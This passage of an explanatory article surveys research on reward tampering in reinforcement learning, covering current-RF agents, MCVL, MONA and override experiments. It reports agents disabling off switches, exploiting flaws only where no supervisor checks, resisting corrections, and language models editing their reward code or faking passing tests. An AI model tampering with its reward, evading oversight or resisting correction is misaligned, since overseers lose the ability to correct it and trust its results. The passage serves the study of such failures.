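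- Either agent may ignore a genuine correction. A direct learner disregards data that it judges uninformative, and a wrong likelihood can make it misjudge them. A counterfactual agent disregards an update that the user would not have made under the safe policy.
- Both methods can require a lot of computation.

The name "direct learning" may also suggest a closer link to the user's wishes than the method provides. To the agent, the intended function is a hidden fact about its environment like any other, and only the designer's assumptions connect it to what the user wants. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

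Everitt and colleagues propose a hybrid that lets the user still intervene. The agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores the possibility that someone will change its learning process. It can plan for ordinary corrections and has no incentive to stop the user from replacing the process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can install a process that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into a plain TI-ignoring one. Until then, the hybrid still has an incentive to seek information, and it fails to anticipate the replacement just as a TI-ignoring agent fails to anticipate a correction.

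### Where the reward function ends

All these designs distinguish the reward function from the rest of the world, but that distinction can be debatable. The earlier board by Everitt and colleagues has movable words borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Everitt and colleagues count pushing the reward word as tampering, but critics replied that it is a perfectly legitimate move in *Baba Is You*. The critics expected the same ambiguity in real problems, where a change to the world may also affect the reward, and thought that current-RF optimization needed a very sharp boundary between the two. Another reader objected that the model neatly labels the actions that affect goals, whereas in reality they are a messy subset of the actions that affect the world.

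Everitt answered that the labels are only a tool for analysis. The agent's actions change the environment, and the labels help researchers separate the effects they want the agent to exploit from those they don't. The agent needs only query access, which means it can use its current reward function to evaluate hypothetical states.

This answers part of the objection. A current-RF agent needs no list of forbidden actions, and it will see no benefit in rewriting its reward function, even in a way nobody foresaw. But the designer still has to decide which function the agent queries. Suppose a supervisor rates a cleaning robot's work and a program converts the ratings into reward. If the reward function is only the program, the ratings are part of the world, and the current program assigns full reward to a future in which the robot has flattered or bribed the supervisor into giving high ratings.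 If the function includes the supervisor's judgement, the robot must be able to find out how the supervisor, as they are now, would judge situations that haven't happened. Choosing the function was easy on the *Baba Is You* board because the designers told the agent which tiles described the reward.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) split the world into a robust part and a "delicate" part, such as a reward function or a user's political beliefs, which the agent should not use as a means to an end. Their agent scores each action as if the delicate part would develop as it would under a default action. This removes the incentive to control the delicate part, but the agent may still change it by accident. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare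 a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. They write that earlier methods, including those for reward tampering, relied on stability without acknowledging it, and that nobody yet knows how to prove a system stable.

### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

Demski distinguishes the "easy problem of wireheading", which current-RF optimization solves, from the "hard problem", which it leaves open. The easy problem is that an agent that maximises the output of a reward mechanism has a motive to seize that mechanism. Observation-utility agents solve this problem. The hard problem arises when the goal is to satisfy a person. The designer then has to define how much the person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to.

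Everitt matched the easy problem to reward function tampering and the hard one to feedback tampering, and equated the current-RF agent with Demski's observation-utility agent. His terms were narrower than those of the 2021 analysis, which counts feedback tampering as a form of RF tampering. He thought RF-input tampering fit neither problem. Demski thought it also had an easy part, which a model-based utility function handles, and a hard part, which remains because no agent's model of the world is perfect.

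Current-RF optimization also leaves open some manipulation of people. A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to manipulate the feedback that will shape its later reward functions, but if its current function rewards a person's satisfaction, changing the person is an effective way to earn that reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It ends up supporting her unhealthy eating and Alice is content, so the assistant has no need to alter its reward function.

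One response to the hard problem is an approval-directed agent, which chooses each action by how much a person would approve of it and doesn't plan to maximise approval over time. Demski's two concerns are that the agent's learned model of human judgement may be unreliable and that agents that plan ahead have obvious advantages. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a related training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in which the agent optimises over a short horizon while its overseer's reward takes the longer term into account. In their tests, which included gridworlds that represent sensor tampering, MONA prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, even when the overseer could not detect the hacking. But a short horizon does not rule out manipulation within a single step. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender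 that looks only one step ahead and chooses clickbait, which pleases users immediately but erodes their trust.

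## Has it worked in learning systems?

### Two value functions on a gridworld

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues tried current-RF optimization on their board with movable words. Their agent was model-free, meaning it learned from experience how good each situation was and did not plan by predicting future states. It trained two value functions, one estimating how many rocks would end up in the goal area and the other how many diamonds, and the current settings of the reward function determined which one it maximised. It began by maximising diamonds and would have switched to rocks if it had accidentally pushed the reward word.

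The standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more observed reward. The current-RF agent did not tamper, and it did much better at collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show both results as graphs and give no numbers in the text.

Everitt and colleagues report no experiment in the August 2019 version of their paper, but they work through a small example by hand. The user wants diamonds, and an expert has already told the agent so. Each search for a diamond succeeds with probability 0.25, and the agent has time for two, so searching is worth 0.5. It could instead ask a "fool", who always answers "rock", and then pick up a rock with certainty. A standard agent values this plan at 1 because the latest answer determines its reward, whereas a TI-ignoring agent values it at 0 because it scores the rock with the feedback it has when choosing a plan.

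The gridworld test was an easy case in two respects. The initial reward function correctly rewarded diamonds, so an agent that stuck to it would do well. The agent also had only two things to value, so it could have a separate value function for each, which would be impractical if the reward function had thousands of possible settings. Everitt and colleagues expected that designers could convert most model-based algorithms to current-RF optimization fairly easily, but that model-free ones might be harder.

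### When someone overrides the agent's actions

The 2019 paper also suggested that the learning algorithm might determine which kind of current-RF agent a designer gets. Q-learning might naturally be TI-ignoring, and Sarsa, a similar algorithm, might be TI-considering. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied the related question of what an agent learns if someone sometimes replaces its chosen action with another.

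Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the entry towards

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. They differ in the next action, $a'$:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in the table.
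- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's own policy, even if someone is going to override it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually carries out, including any override.

Evolution strategies, the fourth method, need no such table. They try variations of a whole policy and favour those that collect the most reward.

In one experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. The reward for completing the task honestly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while the reward for exploiting a flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. Langlois and Everitt trained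 each algorithm 100 times, for ten million steps each time, and each algorithm behaved the same way in every run. The last column of the table follows from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | $-2.6$ |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | $-2.6$ |
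| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | $0.6$ |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | $2.7$ |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa behave as if the supervisor did not exist, and the supervisor catches them almost every time. Empirical Sarsa learns to avoid the intervention by staying where nobody checks. Evolution strategies find the policy that appears to behave well in simulation but exploits the flaw in the reward in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents may be the most desirable, since they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

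Two further gridworlds show the drawback of ignoring interventions. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, but they also drank whisky that made many of their later moves random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Current-RF agents present designers with the same trade-off, because a TI-ignoring agent does not try to prevent accidents or corrections.

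In these results the supervisor overrides actions and never changes the reward function, so they only suggest which algorithms would produce which kind of current-RF agent. Changing the reward function resembles an override in that it also makes the agent's later actions differ from those it would take under its present function. But ordinary Q-learning learns from the reward it observes. If a changed function gives higher rewards, they enter the value table through $R$, and the agent learns to tamper. To become a TI-ignoring current-RF agent, it would also have to compute $R$ with its present function. The convergence proofs also assume a table of values and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state, which no large neural network does.

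### Screening what the agent learns from

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) reports the most substantial test so far. Its method, MCVL, addresses the risk that learning itself will corrupt the agent's goals. An agent that comes across tampered rewards and learns from them will learn to seek more of them, so MCVL checks suspicious experiences before the agent learns from them.

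It works with algorithms that store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. The agent trains two networks. A reward model $\hat R$ predicts the reward for an action, and a value function $\hat Q$ predicts the total reward from then on. Together they estimate how good a course of behaviour is:

$$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\hat R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n\hat Q(s_n,a_n).$$

The first part adds up the predicted rewards for $n$ steps, and the second estimates everything after that. Each new experience consists of a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. MCVL handles it as follows:

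1. If the observed reward is close to what $\hat R$ predicted, store the experience and carry on.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one on the stored experiences alone and the other on the same experiences plus the new one, for the same number of updates.
3. Run both resulting policies from the same starting states and score them with $\hat G$, keeping the two networks frozen as they are now.
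4. Store the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other copy. If it scores worse, discard the experience and restart the episode.

Rocks and Diamonds, one of the environments used to test MCVL, shows why this can work. Each diamond in the goal area gives a reward of $+1$ and each rock gives $-1$, but a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to $+10$. Suppose the agent hits the switch while exploring and then pushes a rock into the goal area. The reward model predicted $-1$, and the mismatch triggers a check. The copy of the agent that trains on this experience learns to gather rocks. The current estimator still assigns rocks a negative value, so this copy scores worse and MCVL discards the experience.

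The method needed the long forecast. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after each single update instead, this did not reliably prevent hacking. One update barely changes the agent's behaviour, and by the time the behaviour does change, the value function already assigns it a high value.

### Seven tasks

The experiments covered four gridworlds and three robot-control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each has a flaw that lets the agent raise its observed reward without doing better at the real task:

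| Task | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A tile pays $+5$, but the agent can trigger it repeatedly only by moving the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut goes unpunished when the supervisor is away, which is half the time |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch raises the observed reward for rocks to $+10$ |
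| Reacher | A robot arm gets $+50$ for staying in one small region for 15 steps |
| Ant | Hitting the ground hard at speed sets off a faulty sensor that adds a large bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with the front tip low sets off another faulty sensor |

Opryshko and colleagues compared MCVL with the ordinary algorithm it builds on and with an "oracle", the same algorithm trained on the true reward. They ran every method with 10 random seeds. The ordinary algorithms learned to exploit the flaws, while MCVL performed about as well as the oracle in all seven tasks without access to the true reward. In the robot tasks, MCVL also did much better than a policy that stopped learning after its initial training, so it did not avoid hacking merely by staying the same.

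The switch in Rocks and Diamonds and the hidden button in Reacher represent RF tampering, while the bucket in Tomato Watering and the faulty sensors falsify the reward function's inputs. In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a world model that the bucket could not distort. This fits the earlier analysis, in which current-RF optimization alone does not prevent input tampering.

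MCVL needs initial training data that contain no hacking, because otherwise the reward model cannot distinguish hacking from real progress. For the gridworlds, the data came from safe versions with the flaw removed. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough, since they almost never triggered the flaw. In Box Moving, MCVL without this initial training hacked as much as the ordinary algorithm, while 300 training steps were enough for all 10 seeds to avoid hacking. MCVL also became worse at detecting hacking when the real environment looked different from the safe one. For example, raising the number of supervisors from 1 to 10, a purely visual change, made detection less consistent.

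Checking made training on the robot tasks take from 1.8 times (Reacher) to 4.2 times (HalfCheetah) as long as usual. MCVL also has to predict where each policy would lead. In most of the experiments it used the environment's true dynamics for this, which a robot outside a simulator would not have. A learned model of the dynamics worked just as well in Box Moving, the only task where Opryshko and colleagues tried one.

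### The guarantee and the frozen reward model

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for each decision to store or discard an experience. Suppose the estimator's score for each copy is within $\epsilon$ of that copy's true performance. If MCVL stores the experience, the copy that learned from it performs at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the copy that didn't. If MCVL discards it, any improvement the agent misses is less than $2\epsilon$. The factor of two arises because the estimator may overrate one copy by $\epsilon$ and underrate the other by the same amount.

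The proof is short, and the assumption does most of the work. Call the reward model's largest error $\epsilon_R$ and the value function's largest error $\epsilon_Q$. If MCVL predicts accurately where each policy leads, then

$$\epsilon\le(1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1})\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\epsilon_Q.$$

For the usual gridworld settings, $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, the right-hand side is about $15.7\,\epsilon_R+0.21\,\epsilon_Q$. Here $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors over all states and actions, including the hacked situations that were deliberately left out of the starting data. The guarantee therefore holds only if the reward model is accurate on hacks without having been trained on any. It also covers only one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over many decisions.

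Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They froze the reward model after its initial training on clean data, removed the check, and let the agent learn from every experience using the frozen model's rewards. This matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks, so forecasting added little in those five.

The clearest evidence for the check comes from Absent Supervisor. Without the check, 9 of the 10 seeds did worse than the oracle's worst seed, while MCVL stayed at the oracle's level. The frozen model also failed in Tomato Watering, but there MCVL had the added help of the undeceived world model, so the comparison is not fair. In Ant, one agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and its predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed.

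### How MCVL differs from the 2021 design

A current-RF agent in the 2021 analysis chooses its actions using its current reward function. MCVL instead uses its current estimator to choose what to learn from, and leaves the choice of actions to the ordinary algorithm. The agent can therefore still hit the switch while exploring. When it does, MCVL only keeps the resulting reward from shaping later behaviour and restarts the episode. A restart may not be possible in the real world, where some tampering is permanent.

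MCVL also has no reward function to query. It learns one from observed rewards and keeps updating it with the experiences it stores.

In other respects MCVL resembles a TI-considering agent, because it predicts how a change would alter its later behaviour and evaluates the result by its current values. Like that agent, it probably resists correction. On the 2021 board, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, a user's correction would produce surprising rewards for diamonds. A copy trained on those rewards would gather diamonds, the current estimator would give that behaviour a low score, and MCVL would discard the correction. Opryshko and colleagues did not test this case, but they warn that a badly calibrated initial estimator can entrench bad preferences.

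### Networks with no reward function to consult

Query access is easy to provide when the reward function is a short program and the agent plans with an explicit model. Everitt and colleagues note that the function's input must also match the way the agent represents the world, for example because designers trained the function on that representation. Many model-based agents instead learn to predict reward from the rewards they have observed. Planning with such a model can look like current-RF optimization, but it does not provide the same safety. If the agent steps on the parameter tiles a few times by accident, a good model will learn that tampering increases reward, and the agent will start planning to tamper. MCVL aims to prevent the reward model from learning this.

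Other networks are even further from the design. Training adjusts them according to reward, but once deployed they may neither receive reward nor compute it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that such a network need not have reward as a goal. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for collecting diamonds may come to value diamonds, and it could then understand exactly how its reward works without aiming to take control of it. Such an agent would already judge plans by its present values, although nobody had designed it to. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, Q-learning settled on a policy that earned far less reward than it could have, which supports part of Turner's account in a narrow setting.

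Abram Demski agrees that nothing in the definition of a reinforcement learner makes it seek control of its reward, but he worries that training cannot rule this out. An agent that accurately models the process that issues its rewards will predict them at least as well as an agent with the intended goal, so no reward ever counts against it. Turner replies that if the agent's values form around diamonds before it knows anything about its training, it may never come to want reward. Demski doubts, with low confidence, that the order of training matters so much in large networks. They disagree about how networks generalise, which a causal influence diagram cannot settle.

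Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They consider agents that plan ahead and have to infer what their reward depends on. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen is equally consistent with its reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can easily test this by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, the second hypothesis is right, and the best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

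The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the agent has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended and that it loses little by running the experiment. The argument does not apply to a current-RF agent with query access, provided that its function refers to the state of the world and not to the camera's reading, because the agent doesn't need to infer its goal from rewards. It still partly applies to MCVL. MCVL's check could discard the result of the experiment with the paper, but only if the reward model already tracked the box and not the camera. Clean starting data fit both hypotheses, so which one the model learns depends on how the network happens to generalise.

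Language models already interfere with their own scoring. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In 45 of 32,768 trials, it then edited the code that computed its reward, which is a clear case of RF tampering. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up a program, had found the correct answer in the grader's memory and disabled part of the timing. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks. It learned to make tests appear to pass, and also began to sabotage work in unrelated tests of its behaviour. These cases show that models sometimes tamper, but the behaviour alone doesn't show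 whether they want reward or have merely learned habits that training rewarded.

Opryshko and colleagues cite reward hacking in language models as one reason for their work, but they tested MCVL only on gridworlds and simulated robots. It would not transfer directly to language models because it needs a store of past experiences and a value function that can score whole policies, whereas developers often train language models on fresh outputs that they use briefly and then discard. The usual gridworld settings also require 10,000 extra training updates for each suspicious experience, which is practical for a network with two hidden layers of 128 units but not for one with billions of parameters.
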